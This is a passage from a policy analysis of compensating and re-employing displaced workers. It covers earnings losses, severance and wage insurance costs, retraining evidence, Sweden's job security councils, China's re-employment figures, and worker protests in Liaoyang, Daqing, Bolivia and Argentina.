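loss = d₁ + d₂/1.05 + d₃/1.05² + … + d₂₀/1.05¹⁹

Here d₁ is the gap in the first year, d₂ the gap in the second, and so on. The total came to 1.4 years of earlier earnings when national unemployment was below 6% and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

The lower figure averages a loss of 1.06 years when unemployment was below 5% and 1.56 years when it was between 5% and 6%. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, so the best guess is a loss nearer one year than 1.4. The higher figure rests on only about two years of data, essentially 1982 and 1983, so it may not hold in other recessions.

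Employers may also lay off their weaker workers, who would have earned less anyway. To check this, von Wachter and two colleagues compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, and got very similar results. When the comparison group also included people who had quit or lost jobs in smaller cuts, the estimated loss fell by about a quarter. The data exclude government employees, whose pensions and skills may transfer less easily, so the losses from a state-managed layoff could be larger.

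Women lost 1.5 years' earnings on average, and 3.3 years' in recessions. Men in their twenties who lost jobs in a recession lost four years' pay, more than any other age group, partly because their pay had been low and would have risen. Men in their fifties lost about two years' pay, but that was 31% of their expected earnings over the next ten years, while the men in their twenties lost 22% of their expected earnings over the next twenty. Last in, first out therefore looks less harmful when losses are measured as a share of expected future earnings than when they are measured in years of past pay.

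Workers elsewhere also suffered lasting losses. Those displaced in Washington State during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis were still earning 16% less five years later. Rud and colleagues' estimate of the loss for British miners is much higher, at four to six years' pay, partly because many miners lived where there was little other work. Money also cannot make up for every harm. Davis and von Wachter cite research on men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, whose death rates rose by up to 100% in the short term, though they describe this as a very bad case.

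### Lump sum, allowance, pension or wage insurance

A lump sum is simple and final. People can use it to move, pay off a debt or start a business, and they keep all of it if they take a new job the next day. But the government has to set the amount before anyone knows how long a worker will be unemployed, and someone who spends it early has nothing left if finding a job takes a long time.

A monthly allowance lasts longer and can stop when a person finds work. This saves money but gives people a reason to delay finding a job or to work without reporting it. The allowance is only as reliable as whoever pays it, as laid-off Chinese workers found when theirs depended on failing enterprises. An early pension removes that risk if the state guarantees it, but, as with the German miners, the cost rises steeply for younger workers, who would also have little reason to learn a new trade.

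Wage insurance starts only when a worker takes a new job, and it covers part of any drop in pay. If a woman who earned $60,000 takes a job at $42,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays her $9,000 a year. The government can see her loss rather than having to predict it, and it pays nothing to an engineer who moves to an equally well-paid job. This avoids much of the overpayment in a uniform offer. Trials suggest that wage insurance can also speed up the return to work. However, people who never find work get nothing, and payments usually stop after a few years, while the losses can last for twenty.

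These forms of payment work best together. A modest lump sum can cover the first months, wage insurance can support people who find lower-paid jobs, and payments that last until the pension starts can be reserved for those close to retirement. The government should pay directly if the employer might fail.

### The bill for one million workers

By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, a laid-off worker who had earned $60,000 a year loses $84,000 in earnings if unemployment is below 6% and $168,000 if it is above 8%. A common American severance formula gives one or two weeks' pay for each year of service. At two weeks, a worker with ten years' service would get about $23,000. Six months of unemployment benefit at half pay would add $15,000.

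| Payment per worker | Amount | Share of loss, low unemployment | Share of loss, high unemployment | Bill for one million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severance of 20 weeks' pay | $23,000 | 27% | 14% | $23 billion |
| Eight months' pay, as in the federal offer | $40,000 | 48% | 24% | $40 billion |
| Full loss at low unemployment | $84,000 | 100% | 50% | $84 billion |
| Full loss at high unemployment | $168,000 | 200% | 100% | $168 billion |

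The loss is measured in years of pay, so it also gives a rough payback period. An employer that compensates a worker in full and does not replace him recovers the money from saved wages in 1.4 years in a good labour market and 2.8 years in a bad one. Full compensation is therefore affordable when the job has really gone, at least for an employer that can borrow for that long, but it is poor value if the employer has to refill the post.

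Each person loses more pay when many people lose work together, because they compete for the same vacancies and employers can be choosier. In Davis and von Wachter's data, the loss is 1.6 years' pay at 5% unemployment, and each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with a further loss of about 0.23 years' pay, or $13,800 for this worker. Unemployment accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in losses between years. The estimate also uses the national rate, so it would understate the loss in a town whose only employer has closed.

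A rough calculation suggests that full compensation costs more per person when more people lose their jobs at once. The US labour force is about 170 million, so one million newly jobless people raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points. If the rate was 5% before, each of them loses about $104,000, and full compensation costs $104 billion. If five million people lose their jobs at once, unemployment rises by nearly three points and each loses about $137,000. Full compensation then costs $683 billion, more than six times as much for five times as many people. Spreading the five million job losses over five years would save about $160 billion, provided that each year's group found work before the next one started looking.

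## Getting people back to work

Spreading job losses over several years saves money only if each year's group finds work before the next one starts looking. Governments have tried to help people find work faster with courses, coaching, subsidies for employers, temporary public jobs and top-ups for people who accept lower pay. It is hard to tell whether these measures work because most displaced workers eventually find some kind of job without help. Even if 85% of a programme's participants are working again, the programme may have made no difference. The best studies therefore compare participants with people who missed out on help by chance.

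### Retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, created in 1962, was for decades the largest US retraining programme for displaced workers. It supported people who lost their jobs to imports or because their employer moved production abroad. Its legal authority lapsed in July 2022, and the government has approved no new groups of workers since, though those approved earlier can still draw benefits. In a typical year between 2001 and 2016, a participant received about $7,500 in tuition and $15,000 in extended unemployment benefit. Participants had to keep proving they were enrolled in a course to continue receiving the unemployment benefit.

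*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), the official evaluation, compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme and found little benefit. But the workers had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so those who trained for two or three years returned to the labour market in a deep recession, while the comparison group had looked for work when firms were still hiring.

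Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, made a fairer comparison by using differences in how readily government investigators approved support. Workers needed approval to join the programme, and the Department of Labor assigned each petition to an investigator mainly according to who had time. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so two groups of workers from the same industry could have different chances of support for reasons unrelated to their skills or prospects. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of their other cases they had approved, and adjusted for some investigators specialising in certain industries. If an investigator's approval share was 10 percentage points higher, a worker's chance of approval rose by 6 points. He then followed about 300,000 displaced workers through payroll records.

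Approved workers lost about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. Roughly two thirds of the gain came from more time in work and the rest from higher pay. A simple comparison of approved and rejected workers would have hidden this gain, because the approved group earned $964 a year less.

The yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. It did not shrink in states where courses lasted longer, so Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date. The jobs people trained for fit this explanation. Between 2001 and 2007 the most popular included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Many people who had lost jobs making men's clothing trained as sewing-machine operators.

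Training raised earnings almost twice as much in counties with high unemployment. Workers there who were approved for the programme were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Most of the earnings gain went to people who moved, although people who choose to move may differ from those who stay. The programme may have neglected one of its most useful benefits. It offered to pay 90% of the cost of relocating or looking for work elsewhere, but spent less than 0.1% of its money on this.

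The direction of Hyman's result is more certain than its size. His figures average over everyone who won approval, but earlier research suggests that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers took up the offer, so he concludes that actual participants must have benefited more. But if the whole benefit went to participants, each gained between $110,000 and $200,000, or four to seven years of their former pay, which is hard to believe. The estimate also depends mainly on borderline petitions, since a lenient investigator makes no difference to an obvious case. After counting tuition, earnings lost during training and the economic cost of raising taxes, Hyman put the return to society at between 0% and 9% a year.

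Most of these workers came from factories. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider group, who took publicly funded training between 2012 and 2024, with similar people who received only job-search help. Among those leaving occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed work. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes an earlier abstract of the study, in which people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general courses. This evidence is weaker than Hyman's, because people who chose training may have been more determined to begin with. The data also end before AI could do much of the work it does now.

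### Wage insurance

Most displaced workers find new jobs, so much of what they lose comes from lower pay afterwards. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that public training budgets are too small to make up much of that loss. Wage insurance directly replaces part of the lost pay. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could skip training and instead receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages, for up to two years.

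Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. These groups are otherwise much alike, but disability insurance rules also change around that age and could affect who goes back to work. The economists therefore made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had rejected, and subtracted the difference they found there from the first one. Their data cover 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

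Being eligible for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than people just too young to qualify, who had earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from starting work about three months sooner.

The new jobs paid no less than those the younger group found, although critics of wage insurance worry that people will settle for worse jobs. The scheme did not encourage people to move into growing industries, which supporters had hoped it would do. The effect was about the same in areas with high and low unemployment. The scheme paid for itself because the government saved on unemployment benefit and collected more tax.

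The comparison may slightly overstate the benefits of wage insurance. The younger workers could get extended benefits only by training, which kept some of them out of work during the first two years. The economists' simulations suggest that this hardly affected the result. But four years is too short to see all the gains from training. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of Virginia data, suggested that wage insurance and training may do about equally well in the long run. If so, wage insurance is the better choice for older workers, who have fewer years to use a new skill.

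Other countries have had less success because their rules kept people out. Canada tested a more generous subsidy of 75%, but only for workers who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Germany required workers to apply before starting the new job. Few people took part in either scheme, and researchers found modest effects in Canada and very uncertain ones in Germany.

### Coaching and Sweden's job security councils

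Job-search help is cheaper than a training course and usually works faster. A coach or caseworker helps people decide what jobs they could do, write applications and prepare for interviews. *Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) reviews earlier experiments, including a compulsory Danish programme that cut the median time in unemployment by 18%. The programme combined frequent meetings with the prospect of a compulsory training course after four months. Some of its effect probably came from people who wanted to avoid the course.

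In Sweden, employers and unions run job security councils that offer coaching without any such threat. White-collar workers and their employers created the first one in the 1970s because they found the public employment service inadequate, and the councils now cover about 60% of the labour force. Employers typically fund the councils with about 0.3% of their wage bill. When a firm announces layoffs, the council gives each eligible worker a personal coach. In the blue-collar scheme Andersson studied, more than 85% of participants started before their last day at work.

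This early start is the most attractive feature of the Swedish system. In the American programme, workers had up to a year after losing their jobs to petition, and investigators then usually took up to 60 days to decide. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) makes speed one of its three principles for helping people displaced by AI, along with commitment and agency.

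Government Executive (2017) reported that more than 85% of displaced Swedish workers find a new job within a year, the best result among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. It suggested the councils as a model for the United States. The OECD's *Back to Work Sweden* also attributes much of this result to cooperation between employers and unions. But the 85% figure and comparisons with other countries can't show how much is due to the councils rather than to a strong economy or a good public employment service.

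Andersson's study was the first to isolate the effect of coaching. Workers qualified for the blue-collar scheme only after twelve months with participating employers, so she compared people just above and just below that limit. Coaching did not clearly reduce unemployment or raise income. It did seem to lead to more stable work, since coached workers were 42 percentage points more likely to find a job that lasted at least 18 months. About 93% of the whole sample, coached or not, found new work during the years she followed them, so a high re-employment rate does not show that coaching works.

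Her results don't rule out that the councils help. The sample near the limit was only 2,449 people, and the true effect could be anything from seven weeks less unemployment to almost fourteen weeks more. Everyone in the sample had also changed jobs about a year earlier, so they knew how to look for work. Coaching might do more for a machinist who last applied for a job 25 years ago. But surveyed participants typically met their coach only three times, which is little help to anyone with serious difficulties.

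Fredriksson, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market*, find that an ordinary layoff in Sweden has no long-run effect on earnings. But after a mass layoff, earnings are 20% lower the following year and stay below normal for many years. Older and less-educated workers in rural areas lose the most. They tend to overestimate their chances of finding a job, so they may waste the notice period. Fredriksson and colleagues recommend short courses for these workers, closely tied to occupations in which employers are still hiring.

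Sweden has introduced a grant for longer study. It replaces 80% of pay, up to a ceiling, for people aged 27 to 62 who have worked at least eight of the past 14 years (Seim and Fredriksson, 2024). Fredriksson and his co-authors doubt that it will reach those who most need retraining. According to Hjortsberg's *Omställningsstudiestödet* (2025), long processing times have limited its effect so far.

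Germany often uses transfer companies for large layoffs. Workers give up their old contract and spend up to a year in a temporary company, where they receive part of their former pay and help with training and finding work. China's re-employment service centres used a similar idea. The closest evidence in Andersson's review is on job-search services paid for by the firm making the layoffs, and it is mixed. In a small Spanish study, people who used these services stayed unemployed longer but later earned more. In the Netherlands, a package of severance pay and early job-search help made people less likely to become unemployed, but it lengthened unemployment overall and lowered later wages. The severance pay may explain the longer unemployment, since people with savings can afford to wait.

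### Hiring subsidies and temporary public jobs

A hiring subsidy makes a displaced worker cheaper to employ, but employers also collect it for people they would have hired anyway. If a government subsidises 100 hires, of which 60 would have happened without the money and 20 replace other workers, only 20 jobs are new. Each new job has therefore cost five times the subsidy.

According to Fredriksson and colleagues, Swedish evaluations found that cutting employers' payroll contributions in struggling regions did little to raise employment. Subsidies for particular people look more promising. *Insatser som leder till jobb* (2026), a review by the Swedish public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, finds that unpaid work practice can lead to a subsidised job and eventually to an ordinary one. The agency recommends keeping these placements mainly for people who are far from finding work, because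 employers may otherwise use the placements to replace regular staff.

China's early tax break went only to firms whose staff were mostly laid-off workers. By 2004 some small firms could qualify if 30% of the year's recruits were laid-off workers, according to the Information Office of the State Council. This requirement was more realistic, but it meant a firm that recruited three people could get three years of tax relief by hiring one laid-off worker.

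Governments can employ people directly in temporary public jobs. Chinese neighbourhoods created "posts for the public good" and gave priority to men over 50 and women over 40. In the research Andersson reviews, public jobs are less likely than training or job-search help to improve people's later prospects. That is a serious objection where firms are hiring, because people in public jobs have less time to look for other work. Where firms aren't hiring, public jobs may be worth funding for the wage and the work itself.

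### How China counted success

Xinhua's *China's social security white paper* (2004) states that about 24 million people registered with the re-employment centres between 1998 and 2003, and that nearly 19 million of them (79%) found new jobs. Yet Xie, an official at the State Council's research centre, gave re-employment rates of 42%, 36% and 30% for 1999, 2000 and 2001. Hongshen Zhu's *Contentious Origins of Authoritarian Social Protection* (2024) reports that a survey by the trade union federation found that 18% of laid-off workers had new jobs.

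The 79% counts everyone who had found a job at any point in six years, while Xie's rates appear to give the share of laid-off workers who found one in a single year, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. Official rates for shorter periods were lower still. China Daily's *Lower re-employment rate for laid-off workers* (2001) reported that 790,000 people, or 11.1% of the total, found jobs in the first half of 2001.

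Xie's low yearly rates can add up to a high total. If they applied in turn to one group of workers, the share still without a job after three years would be:

0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 26%

The other 74% would have found work, which is close to the government's 79%. The yearly rates are more useful for policy because they show that finding work was getting harder. The rates may have fallen partly because the most employable people left the centres first.

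The union's 18% appears to be the share who had a new job at the time of the survey. Zhu takes it from a work published in 2000, so many respondents had probably lost their jobs quite recently. The figure may also be too low because people who worked informally had a reason to hide it, since they could lose their allowance.

These numbers don't measure whether jobs lasted, and people could leave the laid-off count without finding work. In the first half of 2001 the number of laid-off workers fell by 1.37 million, from 7.69 million to 6.32 million. Only 790,000 found jobs, so at least 580,000 must have left the count in another way, such as by retiring or reaching the end of their time in a centre.

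Targets gave officials a further reason to count generously. The government aimed to get 4 million laid-off workers back into work in 2003, and Xinhua's *China met re-employment target in 2003* (2004) reported its announcement that it had succeeded. The government also encouraged part-time, temporary and hourly jobs, which could be a real help to a family but seldom replaced what a state enterprise had provided. Zhu notes that laid-off workers had to contribute without a break to keep employee medical insurance in retirement, and many could not because their new work was unstable.

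Older workers and women had the most trouble finding new jobs. The government classed men as hard to place from age 50 and women from age 40, which suggests that employers began turning women away at a younger age than men. Of the 4.4 million people the government reported placing in 2003, 1.2 million came from these two groups. The five-city household survey had found that these groups were also the most likely to lose their jobs.

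To measure re-employment accurately, a government should follow everyone who was laid off, including those who never registered. It should report how many are working after one year and after three, and how their hours and pay compare with those in their old jobs. To learn whether its programmes affected these outcomes, it also needs a comparison group. If a course has more applicants than places, choosing by lottery is fair and creates a comparison group at no extra cost.

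### When other employers are not hiring

Xie estimated that Chinese cities needed more than 23 million new jobs a year for laid-off workers, young people and migrants from the countryside. With the economy growing at 7% to 8%, they could expect 8 to 10 million. Coaching could not close that gap. If 100 people are competing for 40 jobs, helping 20 of them write better applications mostly changes who gets hired.

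Studies of individual workers count the gains of those who got help, but seldom the losses of those they beat to a job. Andersson could not measure such losses. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn that their calculation for wage insurance might not hold if the scheme covered a much larger share of displaced workers. The scheme worked as well in areas of high unemployment as elsewhere, which shows that eligible people there found jobs faster but not that the areas gained jobs.

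All these tools, apart from public jobs, need employers with vacancies. For Hyman's trainees, those employers were often in another place or industry. Training has one advantage over coaching in a slump, because people give up little by studying when there are few jobs to apply for. The research Andersson reviews finds that the benefits of training tend to be larger in bad times. But trainees still need employers to be hiring when they finish. After a recession, a recovery can provide those jobs. When one kind of work declines permanently, they have to come from growth in another kind, and whether AI will leave other work that can grow is a separate question.

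Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who cannot find a job, and a transfer company mostly postpones unemployment if there are no jobs to move people into. Grants for moving still help if another region is hiring. If none is, then among these tools only temporary public jobs reliably put people to work, as they did for about 400,000 East Germans in 1992. If these jobs paid slightly less than ordinary ones, people would have a reason to leave once hiring resumed, and a day a week for training or job search would make leaving easier.

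## Responding to protest

When a government neither finds work for displaced people nor pays them what it promised, some protest, but most do not. Lee's *The Liaoyang Strike and the Unmaking of Mao's Working Class* cites a Chinese police figure of 1.66 million workers and pensioners protesting in 2003. State enterprises had laid off 28 million people in the six years to the end of 2003, so on these figures more than nine in ten of them did not protest that year. Those who did had usually lost money as well as a job, and they could name the person they thought had taken the money.

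### China's protest counts

Chinese police recorded 8,700 "mass incidents" in 1993, 15,000 in 1997 and 32,000 in 1999, according to Lee. China Labour Bulletin and Rights & Democracy cite official figures of about 10,000 incidents in 1993 and 60,000 in 2003, and the number of participants rose from 730,000 to 3.07 million. The average number of participants per incident therefore fell from about 73 to 51.

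These counts cover every kind of grievance, including farmers' disputes over land. The number of incidents doubled between 1997 and 1999, as layoffs accelerated, but it kept rising to 87,000 in 2005, when layoffs were slowing. Scholars estimate that about a third of the incidents concerned employment (Elfstrom 2019, *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*). The Hong Kong monitoring group that Wen cites counted 100,000 worker protests in 1999, three times the police total for all causes, so the group and the police must have defined a protest very differently.

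Zhu finds that most documented petitions and protests by laid-off workers aimed to make local governments meet their social insurance obligations. Few of the protesters wanted their old jobs back. The number of workers in state and collective enterprises with overdue wages also rose, from 2.6 million in 1993 to 14 million in 2000, according to the official trade unions.

### Liaoyang, March 2002

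The best-documented protest took place in Liaoyang, a north-eastern city of 1.8 million people. Its Ferro-Alloy Factory stopped paying into its workers' pension and medical insurance in 1995, and some staff later went two years without wages. From 1998 a group of workers petitioned courts, ministries and Party offices, accusing the director, Fan Yicheng, of looting the plant. In October 2001 the management needed the workers' congress to approve a bankruptcy. According to Human Rights Watch's *Protest in the Northeast*, officials split the delegates into thirteen groups and put two plainclothes policemen in each. The policemen reportedly destroyed the opposing votes, and the bankruptcy passed.

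The following March, Gong Shangwu, a former mayor who headed the city's legislature, said on television that Liaoyang had no unemployed people. The registered unemployment rate was 3.4%, but official figures showed that 27% of the city's workers were laid off. About 17,000 people from Ferro-Alloy and other factories marched on 11 and 12 March and demanded his resignation.

City leaders met the workers' representatives on the second day. They promised not to arrest anyone and said they had set aside 4.4 million yuan (about $530,000) for back wages, according to China Labour Bulletin's *The Liaoyang Protest Movement of 2002-03* (2003). Five days later plainclothes officers seized Yao Fuxin, one of the organisers. By participants' estimates, which tend to run high, more than 30,000 people marched the next day to demand his release. Police took three more representatives on 20 March.

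The authorities combined arrests with payments. Within weeks, the Ferro-Alloy workers had reportedly received half their back wages and part of their severance. Over the summer, the city reimbursed some medical bills, issued pension insurance cards and gave the poorest families a few hundred yuan or some sacks of flour.

In May 2003 a court sentenced Yao to seven years in prison and another organiser, Xiao Yunliang, to four, for subversion. Prosecutors said they had joined a banned political party, which both men denied. Xiao's lawyer told the court that Xiao was protesting because he had not received his pension for 23 months, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Liaoyang Labor Activist Xiao Yunliang Released from Prison 24 Days*. China's national trade union federation had told a conference in Geneva that the detained men had burned cars, but the chairman of its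 Liaoyang branch told China Labour Bulletin that the protests had been entirely peaceful.

The workers were largely right about their director. Two months before Yao's sentence, a court gave Fan 13 years for smuggling and for causing the loss of state property. The authorities said they had recovered 5.3 million yuan in embezzled funds, assets and bribes, more than the 4.4 million they had pledged for wages. If they had acted on the first petitions, they could have paid the wages before anyone marched, but could not have replaced the 27 million yuan missing from the pension and medical funds.

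### Daqing, the same month

The workers of Daqing, China's largest oilfield, had received much better terms. In late 2000 the oil company offered its surplus staff severance of up to about 100,000 yuan ($12,500), roughly seven years of a Liaoyang technician's former pay. Tens of thousands signed. They said managers had warned that anyone who waited would get nothing, and had promised to treat those who signed like remaining staff when they retired.

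The terms of the severance offer then changed. In China Labour Bulletin's *Daqing Oilfield Workers' Struggle (1)*, a local official whose wife had taken the offer said that the yearly insurance contribution had risen from 2,600 to 3,600 yuan and that the company had cancelled a heating subsidy worth about 3,000 yuan. A household could therefore be about 4,000 yuan a year worse off than it had expected, in a city with long, cold winters. Many former oil workers had also followed official advice to open small businesses and lost their severance money when the businesses failed.

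Three weeks after the company announced the heating cut, 3,000 people marched on its headquarters behind the banner of an independent union committee. By 4 March 2002, more than 50,000 people were protesting. They blocked a Russia-bound train for half an hour, hoping foreigners on board would notice. A woman who had opened a shop with her severance, and did not claim to be poor, told an interviewer that the company had lied.

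The company withheld the March bonus from its current employees and told them to blame the protesters. Police warned workers that they could lose their own jobs if they failed to keep laid-off relatives away from a planned demonstration. Police detained at least 60 people and perhaps 300, mostly for short periods, but had not formally charged anyone by mid-2002, according to Human Rights Watch.

The Daqing protesters may have been treated more lightly because they directed their demands at an employer, whereas the Liaoyang workers joined forces across some twenty factories and called for a politician's removal. Daqing was also richer and produced nearly a third of China's oil, so the government had more money to spend there and more reason to avoid provoking the workers who were still pumping it. Two cities are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

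### Why the protests stayed local

Neither protest grew into a national movement, although several thousand laid-off workers at an oilfield in Hebei province demonstrated in support of Daqing. Lee calls the usual pattern "cellular activism", in which people from one factory, or one category of worker within it, press their own claim. She traces it to how the state had divided responsibility and benefits. The central government had handed control of enterprises to local governments and managers, so workers blamed them when payments stopped. Many still saw the central government as a possible ally against them, and the Liaoyang workers addressed one of their open letters to President Jiang Zemin.

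Workers who marched together could want different things. A former Party secretary at one Liaoyang factory told Lee that laid-off workers wanted an unpaid allowance of 180 yuan a month. Retired workers wanted an extra 1.8 yuan a month for each year of service, and some elderly veterans wanted the full pension of 1,800 yuan instead of half. The city could settle with each group separately. Most families also owned their flats by then, which gave them some security but also property they could lose.

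The sharpest division was between people with and without jobs. A taxi driver in Daqing told Human Rights Watch that the laid-off workers had a point, but that he could not risk supporting them because he had two children to feed. *State and Laid-Off Workers in Reform China* (Cai 2006) attributes weak solidarity to differences in workers' interests and options. Lin, a political scientist, adds that ties between managers and workers, and between current and former workers, could sustain collective action in some places and inaction in others.

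Independent unions were illegal, so nobody could openly link workers at different factories. Miners in Fushun, a coal city near Liaoyang, put up anonymous posters at night announcing the time and place of their blockades. Courts were hardest on people who tried to organise others. In May 2002 two men in Sichuan province received sentences of ten and eleven years after helping steelworkers win concessions over unpaid wages.

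Laid-off workers also had little economic leverage, because they had no production to stop. When a Fushun mine threatened to lay off 20,000 people in 1994, the miners slowed their work, and the provincial government promised not to lay anyone off. By 2002, many of Fushun's miners had already lost their jobs. When they blocked the railway, officials gave each protester 75 yuan (about $9) and sent paramilitary police to remove those who would not leave.

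### Concession together with repression

Local officials deliberately paid the protesters while jailing their leaders. Under a 1992 rule, a mass petition, strike or illegal demonstration in an official's area could block his promotion, so he wanted the crowd to go home quickly and not come back. Money got people to go home, but on its own it would have encouraged workers at other factories in the city to march. The arrests were meant to discourage that.

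Elfstrom tested whether the two responses go together across China. He collected 1,471 strikes, protests and riots by workers between 2003 and 2012, mostly from news reports and websites, and compared yearly changes in each province. Each additional recorded incident was associated with 4.8 million yuan more in spending on the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with riots. It was also associated with 130 more employment disputes decided fully in workers' favour and 66 more split decisions, while rulings for employers did not clearly change. Each recorded incident probably represents hundreds of unreported ones, so the effect of a single strike would be far smaller.

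Elfstrom then ran a stricter test to rule out police spending or court rulings as causes of the unrest. The link between unrest and police spending remained. The link with rulings for workers disappeared, although unrest was now associated with fewer outright wins for employers. He concludes that favourable rulings encourage more people to protest, which is plausible because a worker who sees a neighbour win has more reason to try. But with only about thirty provinces and ten years of data, the stricter test may have been too imprecise to detect an effect of unrest on rulings for workers.

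His data also cover all workers, including many migrants in private factories, and start after most of the state-enterprise layoffs, so they are better evidence of how the Chinese state handles labour unrest in general than of how it responded in 1998. Still, his explanation for the double response fits Liaoyang well. Without a real union to speak for the workers and rank their demands, officials could not know what would satisfy them, so they tried everything at once.

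### Threat-driven redistribution

One-off payments ended individual protests, but China also built a social insurance system that went on to cover most of its people. Zhu argues that governments pay people who might act together against them, a pattern he calls threat-driven redistribution. This adds to the usual expectation among political scientists that a one-party state reserves good benefits for the groups that keep it in power. The threat from a group depends on how many of its members have a grievance and how easily they can mobilise, whether or not they have yet protested. Many laid-off state workers had a grievance, and they could mobilise easily because they had worked and often lived together. Rural migrants were more numerous but scattered, and the system left most of them out.

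Premier Zhu Rongji gave much the same reason in a speech in May 2000. He said only proper social security for laid-off workers could prevent "shocks to social stability", and complained that many places were not collecting contributions from private and foreign firms.

The new system credited laid-off workers for their years in state enterprises as though they had been contributing all along. No money had been set aside for them, so local governments paid pensions out of current contributions. Private firms were the obvious source of these because their employees were young and would not retire for decades. But in normal times local officials had little reason to press private firms for money, since they could spend it only on social insurance and high charges might drive investors away. Zhu therefore uses the amount counties collected from private firms to measure how hard local officials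 were trying.

One study calculated the average share of payroll that larger non-state industrial firms in each county paid into pension, health and unemployment insurance from 2004 to 2007. The national guideline was 28%, but the average in the median county in 2005 was 5.19%. The study then compared these averages with the number of state jobs each county had lost between 1998 and 2003, as a share of its current industrial workforce.

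Counties with more layoffs collected more, but they may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger local governments. Zhu therefore used an instrument, something that affected layoffs but should have had no other connection with insurance collection. Between 1964 and 1972 Mao's government, fearing war, scattered factories across inland counties "near mountains", where bombers would struggle to find them. Planners chose the sites for safety, and many of the factories had little chance once they had to compete. For every 10 percentage points of a county's industrial workforce that these factories still employed in 1998, its later layoffs were about 7 points higher. Zhu estimated the effect of layoffs on collection using only the variation in layoffs linked to these factories, comparing counties within the same prefecture and adjusting for population, tax revenue, migrants and terrain.

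For 2005 the estimate was 0.043. In the median county, layoffs equalled 56% of the industrial workforce, so the effect on the collection rate was:

0.043 × 0.56 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

That is 46% of the median county's 5.19%, so a typical county would have collected a little over half as much without the layoffs. This calculation does not support the much stronger claim in the paper's summary that the number of laid-off workers "explains 46% of the variations" in collection, which would mean that layoffs account for nearly half of the differences between counties.

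The 46% estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 19% to 74%. It is for 2005, the year with the highest estimate of the four. The 2004 estimate is less than half as large and not clearly different from zero. A simple comparison without the instrument gives about 24% for 2005. Some effect still looks likely, because it appears with several measures of layoffs and mostly holds up in Zhu's other checks.

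It is harder to establish whether officials acted out of fear. A county with many failed state enterprises also had many early retirees, and it needed money for their pensions every month whether or not they protested. Zhu adjusts for the number of state employees in each county in 1998, and the result for private firms barely changes, but this may not fully account for pensions that the restructuring itself created. His best answer would be that local governments often left pensions unpaid, so a county that chose to pay must have had a reason. That reason could well have been fear of protest, but a conscientious official would also have paid.

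Zhu tests the mechanism directly with protest data. Counties where state workers had protested the year before collected 1.9 percentage points more from private firms. But the data usually give only the city where a protest took place, so he assigns the protest to all of the city's urban districts and none of the surrounding rural counties. Urban districts may collect more even without protests, and this comparison does not adjust for that.

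The instrument could mislead if old factories raised collection in ways other than through layoffs. For instance, surviving state firms might have offered insurance that private employers had to match to attract workers. Zhu checks for this and finds little sign of it. His result also holds if the factories' direct effect on collection was about half as large as their effect through layoffs. The largest gap is that firm-level data start in 2004, so he could not check whether these counties were already collecting more before the layoffs began.

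### Protest that came years later: Bolivia and Argentina

In 1986, Bolivia's government stopped the tin miners' march on the capital, paid them severance and closed the camps where they had organised for decades. This seemed to solve its problem with the miners. Thousands of families left the camps. Many settled in El Alto, the poor and fast-growing city above La Paz, and others went to the Chapare lowlands to grow coca. Cajías de la Vega calls this a diaspora in the title of her history.

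The miners took their experience of unions, assemblies and blockades with them. In the Chapare, some became active in the coca growers' unions, where Evo Morales rose to prominence. In October 2003, residents of El Alto cut off La Paz in a dispute over gas exports. Soldiers killed dozens of people, and President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, who had helped design the economic programme of 1985, resigned and left the country. His successor resigned in 2005 after further blockades, and Morales won the election that December.

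The dismissed miners were only part of the reason these governments fell. El Alto also had strong neighbourhood associations and a large Aymara population with its own traditions of protest, and people had new grievances over gas, water and coca. But the miners could still organise after the mines closed, and some had moved to the edge of the capital, where a blockade could do far more damage than a strike in a remote mining camp.

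In the early 1990s, Argentina's state oil company, YPF, paid its departing workers well enough to limit resistance. In Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, neighbouring oil towns in Patagonia, many of them put the money into shops or taxis, as the Daqing workers later did, but they had few customers because so many residents had lost their wages. In June 1996 the provincial governor cancelled plans for a fertiliser plant that would have brought jobs. Residents blocked the roads for almost a week, and thousands of them faced down the federal police who came to clear the roads. The governor then came to the barricades and signed an agreement.

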